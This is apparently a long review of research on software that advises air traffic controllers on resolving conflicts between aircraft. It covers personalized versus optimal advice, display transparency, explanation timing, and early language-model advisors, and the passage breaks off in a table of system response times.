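Westin still suggests an experiment with the late version, in which controllers would choose a solution first and then see one of their old ones. This would show whether the recorded solution still represented what they wanted, which early advice cannot show. It would also help determine how many of the 64 rejections were simply changes of mind.

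An advisor that matched each controller's timing would be even harder to build. When the 14 Swedish controllers met the same conflict four times, most acted at quite different times, and only three acted within the same five-second span every time. Westin found no sign that acting later changed the type of solution they chose, so a proposal such as "turn A behind B" may stay acceptable for some time, with only the size of the turn needing an update.

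### What imitation costs

Every proposal in these experiments solved the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. The researchers told the controllers this beforehand so that doubts about safety wouldn't affect the results. The acceptance figures therefore don't show whether controllers would catch an advisor's mistake. Controllers who accept familiar advice faster and more often might do the same when it is wrong.

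An advisor that imitates the controller also gives up much of its value as a second opinion. Suppose a controller makes a mistake in 1 conflict out of 100 and an advisor in 5 out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in

1/100 × 5/100 = 1/2,000

of conflicts. A perfect imitator is wrong whenever the controller is, so both are wrong in 1 conflict out of 100, which is 20 times as often. The imitator makes fewer mistakes than the independent advisor but never catches one of the controller's.

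The comparison is too favorable to the independent advisor, partly because the advisor's mistakes would not be fully independent of the controller's. Both use the same radar data, and the same conflicts may be difficult for both. If the advisor were wrong in 30% of the cases where the controller was, both would be wrong in 3 conflicts out of 1,000.

The controller also has to notice that the advisor is right. In 10,000 conflicts, the independent advisor would be right in 95 of the 100 cases where the controller was wrong, but wrong in 495 cases where the controller was right. The advisor would be the one in error in about five out of six cases where only one of them was wrong, so controllers could easily get into the habit of overruling it.

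Differences in style make this worse. Suppose the controller and the advisor are both right in the remaining 9,405 conflicts but prefer different solutions in 40% of them, roughly the rate at which MUFASA's controllers rejected a colleague's workable solution. That adds about 3,760 harmless disagreements. Only about one disagreement in 46 would then reveal a mistake by the controller, so the controller would have little reason to look closely at any of them.

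The best argument for imitation is that an advisor that shares the controller's preferences removes the harmless disagreements, which makes the remaining ones worth attention. Westin reproduces Kirwan and Flynn's arguments for and against CORA's approach. They include the related point that people can more easily tell when something is wrong with a tool if it behaves like a good controller, and the objection that such a tool will make the controller's mistakes.

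Software could avoid much of that objection by copying a controller's preferences but not their calculations. It would take the controller's usual solution, check it independently against all the other traffic, and propose something else only if that solution failed the check. MUFASA's researchers did something similar by replaying only solutions that worked. Such a tool could catch a turn that brings the aircraft too close to a third one, but it could not help with a conflict that neither the controller nor the software had detected.

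A perfect imitator is an extreme example. Software that had learned a controller's usual habits might catch a slip the controller made when tired, because the slip would not be part of those habits. But it would repeat the controller's regular mistakes, which are the ones a controller is least likely to notice without help.

Westin and colleagues accept that advice matching a controller's own solutions will sometimes reproduce human errors, and they propose using it mainly when a new tool is introduced. Controllers may need to use a tool before they trust it, but may be unwilling to use it until they do, so familiar advice could get them started. As their trust grew, the software would gradually depart from their habits, propose better solutions, and begin to serve as a trainer.

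The experiments tested only the first stage of this plan, for a few hours at most. The second stage requires controllers to resume careful checking just when they have become used to accepting familiar advice. Westin warns that matching advice can raise acceptance and trust regardless of the system's reliability. Controllers would then have learned to trust the software because its solutions resembled their own, and would have no way to judge its advice once the resemblance ended.

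## Machine-learned advice in Italy and Sweden: matching the controller or revealing more

MUFASA's researchers replayed recordings because they had no software that could solve conflicts in a particular controller's style. Several of them then worked on a second European project, MAHALO, which tried to build such software with machine learning and tested it with working controllers in Italy and Sweden. They also wanted to know whether the software had to match the controller, or whether controllers might accept solutions unlike their own if the display made the software's aim clear enough.

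*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible kinds of AI, which differ in strategic conformance and transparency. Strategic conformance is the match with the controller's own way of solving conflicts, and transparency is how much of the system's inner working or aim the display shows.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
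| **Low conformance** | "Stupid": strange advice, for no visible reason | "Peculiar": strange advice, but the reason is clear |
| **High conformance** | "Confusing": the right advice, for no visible reason | "Perfect": the right advice, and the reason is clear |

The researchers expected transparency to help most when the advice differed from what the controller would have done.

### Building the three advisors

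*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes how the project prepared its advice. Each controller first solved six different conflicts by hand, each repeated six times in rotated versions, for a total of 36. Every conflict involved two aircraft on a collision course at the same level. The researchers then created three advisors, called personal, group and optimal. All three would propose turning one aircraft, but their proposals could differ in which aircraft to turn, when, which way and how far, and in the target closest point of approach (CPA).

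For the personal advisor, the researchers planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions. Its input would be a picture of the conflict, and its output would be which aircraft to turn and by how much, in steps of about five degrees. An earlier study, *Conformal automation for air traffic control*, had done this with 12 novices, and the networks predicted consistent people best. In MAHALO, the networks performed poorly because six solutions to each conflict were too few. The researchers instead built each personal model from patterns they found in the controller's six solutions, so the personal advice in the experiment was not machine-learned, despite the project's aim.

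The advice was not always very personal either. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way all six times, but most varied which aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the distance. The advice also moved only one aircraft, so it could never match controllers who turn both slightly. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's closing report, acknowledges this limitation.

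The group advisor used a neural network trained on all participants' solutions. The Italian version was trained on 720 solutions. The Swedish version was trained on 1,296, including the 720 from Italy, so more than half of the solutions behind its advice to Swedish controllers were Italian.

The optimal advisor used no data from controllers. It relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score, in this case one that rewarded keeping aircraft apart and detours short. The program chose headings indirectly by adjusting an older algorithm, mainly its separation distance and how far ahead it acted. That algorithm steers aircraft as if they repelled one another and were attracted to their destinations. The researchers gave the program different options in the two countries, so its advice was quite different in each.

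### Three displays and eighteen runs

The controllers came back six weeks later in Italy and four weeks later in Sweden. Thirty-four took part, but the researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 Italians and 14 Swedes. Software now accepted flights into the sector, cleared them to climb and descend, and passed them on. The controllers supervised it and responded when it proposed a solution to a conflict.

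There were two conflicts, one between tracks crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. Each controller met each conflict nine times, once for every combination of the three advisors with three displays:

- a line showing the advised heading
- the line and a solution-space diagram, which marks unsafe headings and speeds much like the fuller display MUFASA's trainees had used
- the line, the diagram and a short text explaining the solution, including the CPA it aimed for

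Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft. After each response, the simulation paused while the controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

### Each conflict had a different favourite

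Agreement differed significantly between advisors in three of the four cases, but their ranking changed each time. The last column shows how much controllers changed the distance at which the aircraft would pass.

| Conflict | Agreement with the advice | Average change to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimal above personal and group | Optimal 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
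| Italy, 134° | Depended on the display | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimal above group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group above optimal | Largest for optimal |

The Italian result at 68 degrees is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of personal advice. Controllers agreed more with the optimal solution than with the one supposedly modelled on them, and rated the optimal one as more like their own. They changed the personal advice by more than a mile and a half on average, so the model had probably misjudged the distance they wanted. This casts doubt on the model, but it doesn't show that controllers dislike advice that matches their habits.

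The Swedish results fit the original idea better. Swedish controllers accepted personal advice largely as it stood, and in the 68-degree conflict they responded to it faster than to group advice. But even there they agreed with the optimal advice more than with the group advice, while changing its distance by two miles on average. A high rating for agreement evidently did not mean that they would leave the advice alone. (The advisors differed significantly in this measure overall, but no single pair of them did.)

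For some controllers, two advisors also gave nearly the same advice, which made them harder to compare. Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure. Where ratings changed, they tended to fall as the display showed more information.

### Early in Italy, late in Sweden

The optimal advisor is the hardest to interpret because it behaved so differently in the two countries.

| | Italy | Sweden |
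|---|---|---|
| Advice appeared | About 20 seconds into the scenario | 96 to 114 seconds into the scenario |
| Compared with most personal models | Earlier | Later |
| CPA aimed for, 68° conflict | 6.6 miles | 10.7 miles |
| CPA aimed for, 134° conflict | 7.7 miles | 10.5 miles |

In Italy the advice came early and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees. In Sweden it came later than most controllers had acted in the first session, and it aimed for more than twice the minimum separation. If Swedish controllers disliked the advice, the reason could be the delay, the excessive separation or the turn needed to achieve it.

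The effects of delay and distance are hard to separate because turning later and aiming for a wider gap both require a larger turn. In the earlier example, two jets crossing at a right angle are six minutes from colliding, and a turn of 12 degrees makes them pass 6.6 miles apart. Waiting another 85 seconds, roughly the difference between the two countries, raises the turn to 16 degrees. Aiming for 10.5 miles without waiting raises it to 19 degrees, and doing both raises it to 25. In the first session the traffic moved at twice its real speed. If it did so again in the main experiment, the delay equalled 170 seconds of flight, and the turn would be 23 degrees with the delay alone and 36 with both. The delay could therefore have affected the turn more or less than the distance did, depending on the speed of the traffic.

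The optimal advice was late and wide in both Swedish conflicts, but controllers rated it well in one and badly in the other. This suggests that late advice can succeed, at least when controllers can adjust it. The poor result at 134 degrees cannot be attributed to lateness, because the distance was just as unusual.

Comparing the countries is even less informative, because the controllers were different people, the group advisor had learned from different data, and only the Swedish controllers could reject a proposal. Westin and colleagues sensibly analysed the two countries' results separately.

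The experiment also could not show what happens when advice comes too late to work. Controllers sent clearances by data link instead of speaking to pilots, and the aircraft lost no time during the pause for ratings. According to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* page, the simulator could model wind and pilots' delays, but the team left out some of its features to keep the experiment controlled. Also, when an advisor aims for 10.5 miles of separation, delay can reduce that distance considerably before the aircraft come within five miles of each other.

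Cocchioni and colleagues nevertheless recommend that software give its advice before the controller has decided how to act. The recommendation is reasonable, given how often URET's alerts came after controllers had found the conflict themselves, but MAHALO did not test it. A direct test would keep the traffic, the advised turn and the time left before the conflict the same, and vary only how long controllers had been watching before the advice appeared. If controllers liked the advice less after watching for longer, it would probably be because they had already made a plan, since the manoeuvre would be no harder.

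### How far apart controllers like to keep aircraft

Westin and colleagues examined whether the distance that controllers preferred could more simply explain the changing rankings. In the first session, controllers' average distances tended to fall into two clusters. The researchers divided each country's controllers into two equal groups by how close their usual distance was to the optimal advisor's.

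The difference was clearest when the display included the text. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the typical (median) controller in the closer group did not change the distance, while the typical controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 miles. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the typical controller reduced the distance by 1.05 miles in the closer group and 3.24 miles in the farther group.

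These groups were small, with nine controllers in each Italian group and seven in each Swedish one, and the division between them was sometimes arbitrary. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, a controller whose usual distance was 1.0 mile from the advisor's and one whose distance was 1.1 miles from it could end up in different groups. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts gave 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. The researchers found 11, and in 10 of them the closer group responded better. That is too one-sided to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the measures overlap, since a controller who disagrees with advice is also likely to change it.

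A controller's preferred distance between aircraft would be convenient for software to learn. It is a single number that controllers could set themselves, and the software could still choose which aircraft to turn and how. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for personalized advice. One fixed distance would not suit all conditions, since a controller may want a wider margin in bad weather.

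An algorithm's "optimal" solution is only the best among the options its designers allow, according to the score they have chosen. In the Swedish results, the advisor's score favoured short detours, yet the advisor aimed for distances between aircraft that both groups of controllers thought too large. By reducing these distances, the controllers probably shortened the flights while still keeping the aircraft well over five miles apart.

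### Why revealing the aim can increase disagreement

MAHALO's text display gave the software's target distance between aircraft as a number, which controllers could dispute. Suppose a controller likes aircraft to pass 6 miles apart and the software aims for 8. In the example of the crossing jets with four minutes left, 6 miles takes a 16-degree turn and 8 miles takes a 22-degree one. The two lines look much alike on the screen, and the controller may accept the advice without noticing the difference, which becomes obvious once the text gives the distance as 8 miles.

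Something like this seems to have happened in the Italian 68-degree conflict. With only the line, controllers in the farther group agreed with the optimal advice more than the closer group did. With the text, the closer group agreed more, although this second difference was not statistically significant. In the 134-degree conflict, agreement with personal and optimal advice fell as the display revealed more, while agreement with group advice rose. Agreement with personal advice may have fallen because the personal models had got some controllers' distances wrong and the text showed the error.

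A better display can lead controllers to reject more of the software's advice. Suppose software makes ten proposals, eight good and two bad. A controller who sees only the headings accepts all ten. If a better display leads the controller to reject the two bad ones, acceptance falls from 100% to 80%, but the controller's decisions improve. CORDIS makes the same argument with a thought experiment about software that works poorly. Transparency should lower agreement with that software, so a designer who judged displays by acceptance would reject the display that worked.

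The argument applies only partly to MAHALO, because all the advisors were designed to give safe advice and the disagreement was mostly about margins. A controller who spends ten seconds changing 8 miles to 6 gains little safety and uses up some of the available time. According to CORDIS, an advisor can also increase workload in this way, because the controller has to work out a solution and also compare it with the advisor's.

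Disagreement can also be about more than taste. In an experiment with simulated traffic, described in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues showed controllers which other aircraft an automated agent was treating as relevant. The controllers noticed that the agent had included an aircraft whose speed differed by only 12 knots, too little to cause a catch-up problem. They could hardly have worked that out from the clearances alone.

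Cocchioni and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion from MAHALO that advice helped most when it matched the controller and revealed little, a combination they call "confusing". They think transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. The results hardly support this, since controllers in one conflict preferred the optimal advice and transparency had no overall effect. Controllers who have never seen the software's goals also have little chance of noticing when it stops doing the right thing.

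Their guidelines are more cautious. They recommend that software look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where this is safe, and explain any departure from them. None of MAHALO's displays could give that explanation. The text gave the software's target distance, but not why it was better than the controller's.

### Learning a controller's habits from data

MAHALO's personal models failed mainly for lack of data. Recordings of real traffic are hard to learn from because controllers solve conflicts so early that the recordings rarely show one, and because it is difficult to tell which controller made which decision. *Trajectory planning for conflict free trajectories* describes one way to use past flights despite these problems. It treats whether and when a controller acts as a separate learning problem from which manoeuvre the controller chooses.

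For *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, Guleria, Tran and colleagues in Singapore collected their own data instead. They had one controller solve 612 simulated conflicts and another 571. At MAHALO's rate of 36 conflicts in a three-hour session, each controller would need about fifty hours.

The method, behaviour cloning, trains software on a person's decisions until it can predict what that person would do in a new case. The software predicts a manoeuvre in steps: which aircraft to move, when to start, which way to turn it, how far it should leave its route and where it should rejoin. Each prediction becomes an input for the next, so a mistake about which aircraft to move affects every later step.

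The two controllers had different habits. The first moved the aircraft that was farther from the crossing point in 432 of 612 conflicts and consistently sent it behind the other. The second moved the nearer aircraft 323 times and the farther one 248 times. The software correctly predicted which aircraft the controller would move about 95% of the time for the first and 94% for the second. Always guessing each controller's usual choice would have been right only 71% and 57% of the time, so the software had learned much more than a simple preference.

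Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, extended the work to eight controllers. The models still chose the right aircraft more than 92% of the time, with average heading errors of up to about 5 degrees. An error of that size can matter, because with four minutes left in the crossing example, a 15-degree turn makes the aircraft pass 5.5 miles apart, but a 10-degree turn gives only 3.7. A second version, which used reinforcement learning guided by a controller's solutions, lost separation in one of 612 test conflicts, so imitation still needs the independent safety check described earlier.

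#### Did controllers choose their own style?

Guleria showed the two original controllers 100 conflicts each. For each one, they could choose their own recorded solution, the model's prediction of what they would do, or the other controller's solution.

The more experienced controller strongly preferred solutions in his own style, choosing the other controller's in only 3% of conflicts. The less experienced one showed no preference for his own style. He chose his own solution in 24% of conflicts, the model's in 44% and his colleague's in 32%. Guleria counts the first two together as a 68% preference for his own style, but two of the three options were in that style, so picking at random would have given 67%.

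Guleria suggests that matching may matter mainly to experienced controllers with settled habits. Evidence from two people cannot establish that, but the suggestion fits the evidence that personal models work best for consistent controllers.

Both controllers chose the model's prediction more often than their own recorded solution. The experienced one, who could choose several options at once, chose the prediction 79% of the time and the recorded solution 55% of the time. A likely reason is that the model had learned from hundreds of decisions and smoothed out the odd ones, while a single recording may show a solution the controller would not repeat. This could also help explain why MUFASA's controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. If so, a good model of a controller might give more acceptable advice than a replay of the controller's own solutions.

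#### A compromise between habit and efficiency

In another experiment, six other controllers ranked three solutions to each conflict: one the model had learned from controllers, the one with the shortest travel time, and a compromise between the two. They ranked the learned solution first 61% of the time, the shortest 23% and the compromise 16%. The compromise was the most common second choice.

The advice these controllers chose from was not tailored to them, so the result is better evidence for solutions that look like a controller's work than for personalized ones. They objected to the shortest solution because it left too little room for uncertainty, which again suggests that distance matters more than style. The display may also have influenced them, since it always showed the learned solution in green and the shortest in red.

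The compromise itself has a mathematical problem. Guleria gave each possible manoeuvre a score and chose the lowest. If T is its travel time, T′ the travel time of the learned solution and α the weight given to matching the controller, the printed formula is

score = (1 − α) × T + α × (T − T′) = T − α × T′.

T′ is the same for every manoeuvre in a given conflict, so the shortest manoeuvre always has the lowest score, whatever the value of α. Since the controllers saw a compromise that differed from the shortest solution, the software presumably used some other formula. A designer who wanted to copy the method would first have to define similarity to a controller. Travel time is a poor measure of it, because turning A behind B can take as long as turning B behind A.

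#### Work from 2025 onwards

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, concludes that personalized advice tends to raise acceptance but needs a lot of data from each controller. It suggests training a model on many controllers first and then adjusting it to each one. Several of the models it covers, including Guleria's, leave out level changes, even though many controllers prefer them, and adding them would require still more data. The survey also raises Westin's concern about misplaced trust in such advice, a danger that researchers in this field have seldom examined.

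Controllers could instead tell the software what they want. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, tests whether a language model can filter and sort a solver's solutions by a stated policy. The model succeeded in most of the simple, artificial cases tested. This approach would avoid fifty hours of recording, but it depends on controllers describing their habits accurately. The Swedish controllers in MUFASA's follow-up often didn't do what they said they preferred.

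A European trial at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, compared the two sources of advice more directly. According to Unmanned Airspace, eight controllers with more than ten years' experience handled traffic with a conflict detection tool alone, with the tool plus advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with the tool plus advice based on expert judgement. The organisers had no results to report at that stage.

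According to the survey, most of these models still produce one fixed solution, although the conflict keeps changing. This weakness matters when advice comes late, because a turn that is large enough when proposed soon becomes too small. The software would have to keep recalculating the turn and at some point switch to another manoeuvre, as the controller would.

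## Explanations tested on controllers, and the time they take

MAHALO's displays showed the software's goal but not the reason for it, and showing more information had no overall effect on how controllers rated its advice. An explanation goes further by giving controllers, in terms they can use, the reason the software proposed one manoeuvre rather than another.

A tool can provide transparency without an explanation, or the reverse. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conflict detection tool for air traffic controllers (ATCOs). If controllers can see the neural network inside it, the tool is transparent, but the network is too complex to serve as an explanation. If the tool reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" but its workings are hidden, controllers get an explanation without transparency.

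That message is enough to explain an alert but not advice, because a controller who already knows about the conflict wants to know why B should climb when A could simply turn. The controller also needs the explanation in time. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, includes "appropriate timing" in its definition of explainability, and time was one of controllers' main complaints when researchers showed them explanations.

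### The solution alone, a heat map or a storyboard

A European project called ARTIMATION tested three ways of presenting the same advice (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of flight paths. It scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It then keeps mostly the best sets, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process.

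The three displays were:

- the solution alone, with the new paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft
- a heat map, which added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts
- a storyboard, which showed the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if they did not act at once

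Of the 21 participants, 11 were experts, mostly instructors, and 10 were students about to leave for their first control centre. For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of recorded traffic and then saw the advice for up to a minute, though they could move on after 30 seconds. They drew the solution they would choose and answered questions about the display.

All 11 experts and six of the students preferred the solution alone. Three students preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. Participants rated the solution alone significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays and easier to use than the storyboard. Their trust in the advice did not differ significantly between displays.

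Participants also thought they understood the advice better with the solution alone, which included no explanation, than with the storyboard. Experts rated their understanding of how the software had produced the advice at 4.0 out of 5 with the solution alone, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, although the differences within this group were not significant. The researchers asked participants whether they understood but did not test their understanding, and a simple display may just contain less to find confusing.

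The researchers also recorded brain activity as a sign of how willing people were to accept what they saw. On this measure, experts tended to react better to the storyboard than to the solution alone, though afterwards they unanimously said they preferred the solution alone. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts' instinctive reaction differed from their considered opinion. The difference in brain activity was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against the preference they stated.

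Experts liked seeing only the solution, mainly because they could decide faster. They worried that they would lose time trying to understand the software's proposal and fall behind the traffic. Some participants said that the heat map hid information on the radar and that the storyboard could take up too much attention. Participants also had plenty of time in the experiment. Nobody could move on before 30 seconds had passed, whereas in the earlier example of two crossing jets with four minutes left, a 15-degree turn has to begin within 23 seconds.

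The solution-only display also had the advantage of resembling tools that controllers already used, and participants had little training with the other two. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these two designs than against explanations in general. Fennedy and colleagues doubt that the two designs were really explanations, because the displays revealed more of what the algorithm had done without ensuring that anyone understood it. The heat map did not show why the algorithm preferred one safe path to another. The storyboard came closer by including an alternative, but it was the algorithm's and might not be the one the controller had in mind.

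Both displays contained information useful to a controller short of time. The edge of a green area showed how long the controller could delay a turn, and the storyboard showed what a delay would require. Designers could add that information to the simple display and leave out the rest.

Participants saw little use for the advice in conflicts between two aircraft and more in conflicts between three or more. But they thought the heat map and storyboard explanations were less suitable for such complex situations, because these explanations took longer to study.

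### More time in flow planning than in tactical control

Another European project, TAPAS, compared Spanish flow managers, who plan traffic a day ahead, with tactical controllers, who may have only minutes. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes three-day simulations with both groups.

For the flow managers, a neural network decided how long to delay each flight on the ground so that no sector received too much traffic. A separate program gave the main factors behind each decision and those that favoured an alternative. The managers found these explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. They had no use for a record of every calculation step during planning, but thought it would help in training and in certifying the software. They wanted more detail on a solution's effects, such as how much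 delay it saved and how many flights it affected.

The tactical controllers used a prototype that made predictions ten minutes ahead and updated them every 30 seconds. It listed each conflict with its timing, its severity and a ranked set of solutions. The controllers wanted to see only the aircraft involved, the time left, the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA), the best solution and when the aircraft could resume its route. They tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, provided these solved the conflict. Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they often had so little time.

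The tactical prototype had no explanation component, partly because its designers expected controllers to have no time for one. Its trial showed that controllers could work without explanations, but not whether a short one would have helped, so the result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems.

Valle and colleagues conclude that trust in the software matters more to users than explanations do, and that users gain this trust by seeing the software work. The flow managers already trusted a EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays, although they could not see its inner workings. Users appreciated explanations of the new software during training, but rarely looked at the explanations again once they understood its approach.

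### What eight controllers wanted explained

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers from four countries about when they would want an explanation for an AI system's advice. The controllers had an average of 7.8 years' experience, and each interview lasted between two and three and a half hours. The controllers imagined handling a busy sector when an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. The researchers then asked, for each of 11 goals a controller might have, whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

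| Goal or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the advice | 6 |
| Finding out why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Making small changes to the advice | 4 |
| Weighing the effect on another sector | 4 |
| Doubting an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
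| Agreeing with the advice | 1, on request only |

The other two goals were to check that the advice was safe and to detect bias, such as a tendency to deal with higher aircraft first. Controllers strongly wanted explanations for both purposes.

The four controllers who wanted reasons when they disagreed with the advice thought the software might have detected something they had missed. One said an explanation could completely change their decision. Others saw no point in studying the reasons for advice they had already rejected. Doubting the system did not make many controllers want explanations either, and one said that people who distrust the AI would be sceptical of its explanations too.

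The most unanimous demand concerned reports and talks with supervisors, which the controllers tended to rank last among the 11 goals. They tended to rank safety first, although the rankings did not differ significantly overall. Two of them thought AI could word a report to protect the controller. This purpose differs from finding out why the software gave its advice, and the two may conflict after an incident.

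One controller suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. Another wanted reasons at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. If that controller meant Maastricht's near-term alert, the explanation would have to appear eight or nine minutes before the predicted loss of separation, when many predictions are still uncertain. If the controller meant the short-term conflict alert, it would have to appear four or five minutes before, which is more practical. Software could not meet either deadline if a late clearance or a pilot's mistake created the conflict.

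The controllers gave these opinions about an imaginary system while managing no traffic. As in MUFASA's follow-up, stated preferences may not match behaviour, so a controller who asks for a "Why?" button may not press it in a busy sector.

### Disagreeing while the aircraft converge

An explanation is most likely to change a controller's decision when the controller disagrees with the advice and has to choose between two solutions. Reading the explanation is also most likely to delay the manoeuvre in this case, because a controller who agrees with the advice can act at once.

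Suppose that, in the example of the crossing jets, the controller needs 15 seconds to respond to the advice, not counting reading, and the aircraft starts to turn 17 seconds after the clearance. The table gives the time left for reading if the aircraft are to stay 5 miles apart.

| Time to collision when the advice appears | 15-degree turn | 20-degree turn | 30-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 111 seconds | 165 seconds | 219 seconds |
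| 4 minutes | None | 45 seconds | 99 seconds |
| 3 minutes | None | None | 39 seconds |
| 2 minutes | None | None | None |

At six minutes, a controller with nothing else to do can read a long explanation. At four minutes, the controller still has some time, but only if the aircraft makes a sharper turn, which the software has to recalculate while the controller reads.

Most of the reading would also be wasted. In the earlier invented example of an independent advisor whose style differed from the controller's, only about one disagreement in 46 revealed a mistake by the controller. If each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, the controller would read for about 15 minutes to find one of their own mistakes. Without the differences in style, it would take about two minutes. Skipping explanations is therefore reasonable most of the time, though a controller who does so could miss a serious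 mistake.

Less obviously, a controller who agrees with the advice and skips the explanation may not discover that the software reasoned differently. In the earlier example, both want to turn A behind B, but only the software does so because of C. If the controller had not noticed C, the explanation would have been worth reading even though the two solutions were identical.

### Making reasons quicker to use

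One remedy is to explain only the difference between two solutions. Fennedy and colleagues recommend these contrastive explanations because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. If a controller plans to turn aircraft A, "Turning A conflicts with C in three minutes" may be enough. It takes a couple of seconds to read, and the controller can check it on the radar.

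However, the software must identify which alternative the controller is considering. It could predict this from the controller's past solutions, but controllers vary so much that it would often explain the wrong alternative. Controllers could also enter their own solution and see whether it causes a conflict, as Maastricht's near-term tool already allows. This takes a few seconds but needs no text.

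With a display of constraints, like those in MUFASA and MAHALO, the software doesn't have to guess which option the controller prefers, because the controller can check that option on the display. If it is unsafe, the controller has the most important reason to give it up. The display doesn't explain why the software prefers a different option when the controller's is also safe, but a controller short of time can do without that reason.

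Even simple graphics leave some behaviour unexplained. In the experiment by Procter and colleagues with two automated agents, both displays circled the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant, and one also drew the agent's plans for those aircraft. Controllers saw advantages in having complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". They could not understand why the simpler agent kept one flight on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let the flight resume its own route. Circles around other aircraft could not explain why the agent had not given that instruction. The controllers were only watching, so the study does not show whether they could have used either display in time.

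Designers can also provide reasons on request, in layers. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, did this for an assistant that puts arrivals and departures in order at Alicante airport's control tower. They set a reading time for each layer:

- an overview of expected traffic, in under 5 seconds
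- the proposed change and a brief reason, in under 10 seconds
- the data behind the change, in under a minute
- a record of all changes for review after the shift, in one to five minutes

These are design targets, not measured reading times. To meet the ten-second target, the team reduced the brief reason to the time an aircraft should use the runway and the call sign of the aircraft it had swapped places with. This is quick to read, but it hardly explains the change because it leaves out the cause, such as an arriving aircraft slowing down. Reasons on request also work only if the controller suspects that something needs explaining, and a controller who agrees with the advice or has become complacent doesn't suspect this.

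Explaining the advice after the shift removes the time pressure. ARTIMATION's participants, TAPAS's users and the controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed all saw more use for detailed explanations in training or review than during live work. If controllers learn in review what the software tends to overlook, they can judge its advice faster during live work. But this cannot help with an unusual conflict that nobody has reviewed. The software must also save the information it had when it gave the advice, or the explanation may rely on later events.

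None of these studies compared the remedies under real time pressure. For an urgent conflict, constraints on the radar display seem the most promising, because the controller can see what is safe without having to read anything.

### Language models as advisors

A language model could answer almost any question a controller asked, including why it had not turned aircraft A. It can also control simulated traffic. In an early experiment that involved no controllers, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, let models query a traffic simulator, issue commands and check the results. With access to notes from earlier conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 119 of 120 conflicts involving two to four aircraft.

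Later work has trained models for the task. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, a 2026 study involving NASA, Xue, Verma and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to steer one aircraft past five others. Training raised its success rate across 1,000 runs from 65.9% to 94.8%. An ordinary neural network trained on the same task reached 96.1% with far fewer adjustable parameters. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) likewise found that, in simulations of small drones, a model without special training had many near collisions and trained versions did better.

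#### How long they take

Delay depends heavily on the hardware and on how much text the model has to process. Andriuškevičius and Sun used a cloud service that could process a prompt of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in about a fifth of a second. On a university computer running the open model Llama 3, the same prompt would have taken about 13 minutes, longer than most of the conflicts would last. An agent may also need to call the model several times to resolve one conflict.

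More recent systems are usually fast enough for a single answer. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) describes a resolver that uses no language model and chooses a manoeuvre in about 8 milliseconds. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues had nine models write a controller's radio messages. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (preprint, August 2026), Chang, Pham and colleagues tested how well models understand instructions and pilots' readbacks. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether pilots have read instructions back correctly.

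The last column of the table shows the effect of each delay for the crossing jets and a 15-degree turn, where each second of delay reduces the distance between the aircraft by about 43 metres.

| System | Task | Typical time | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-RL | Choose a manoeuvre | 0.008 seconds | Under 1 metre |
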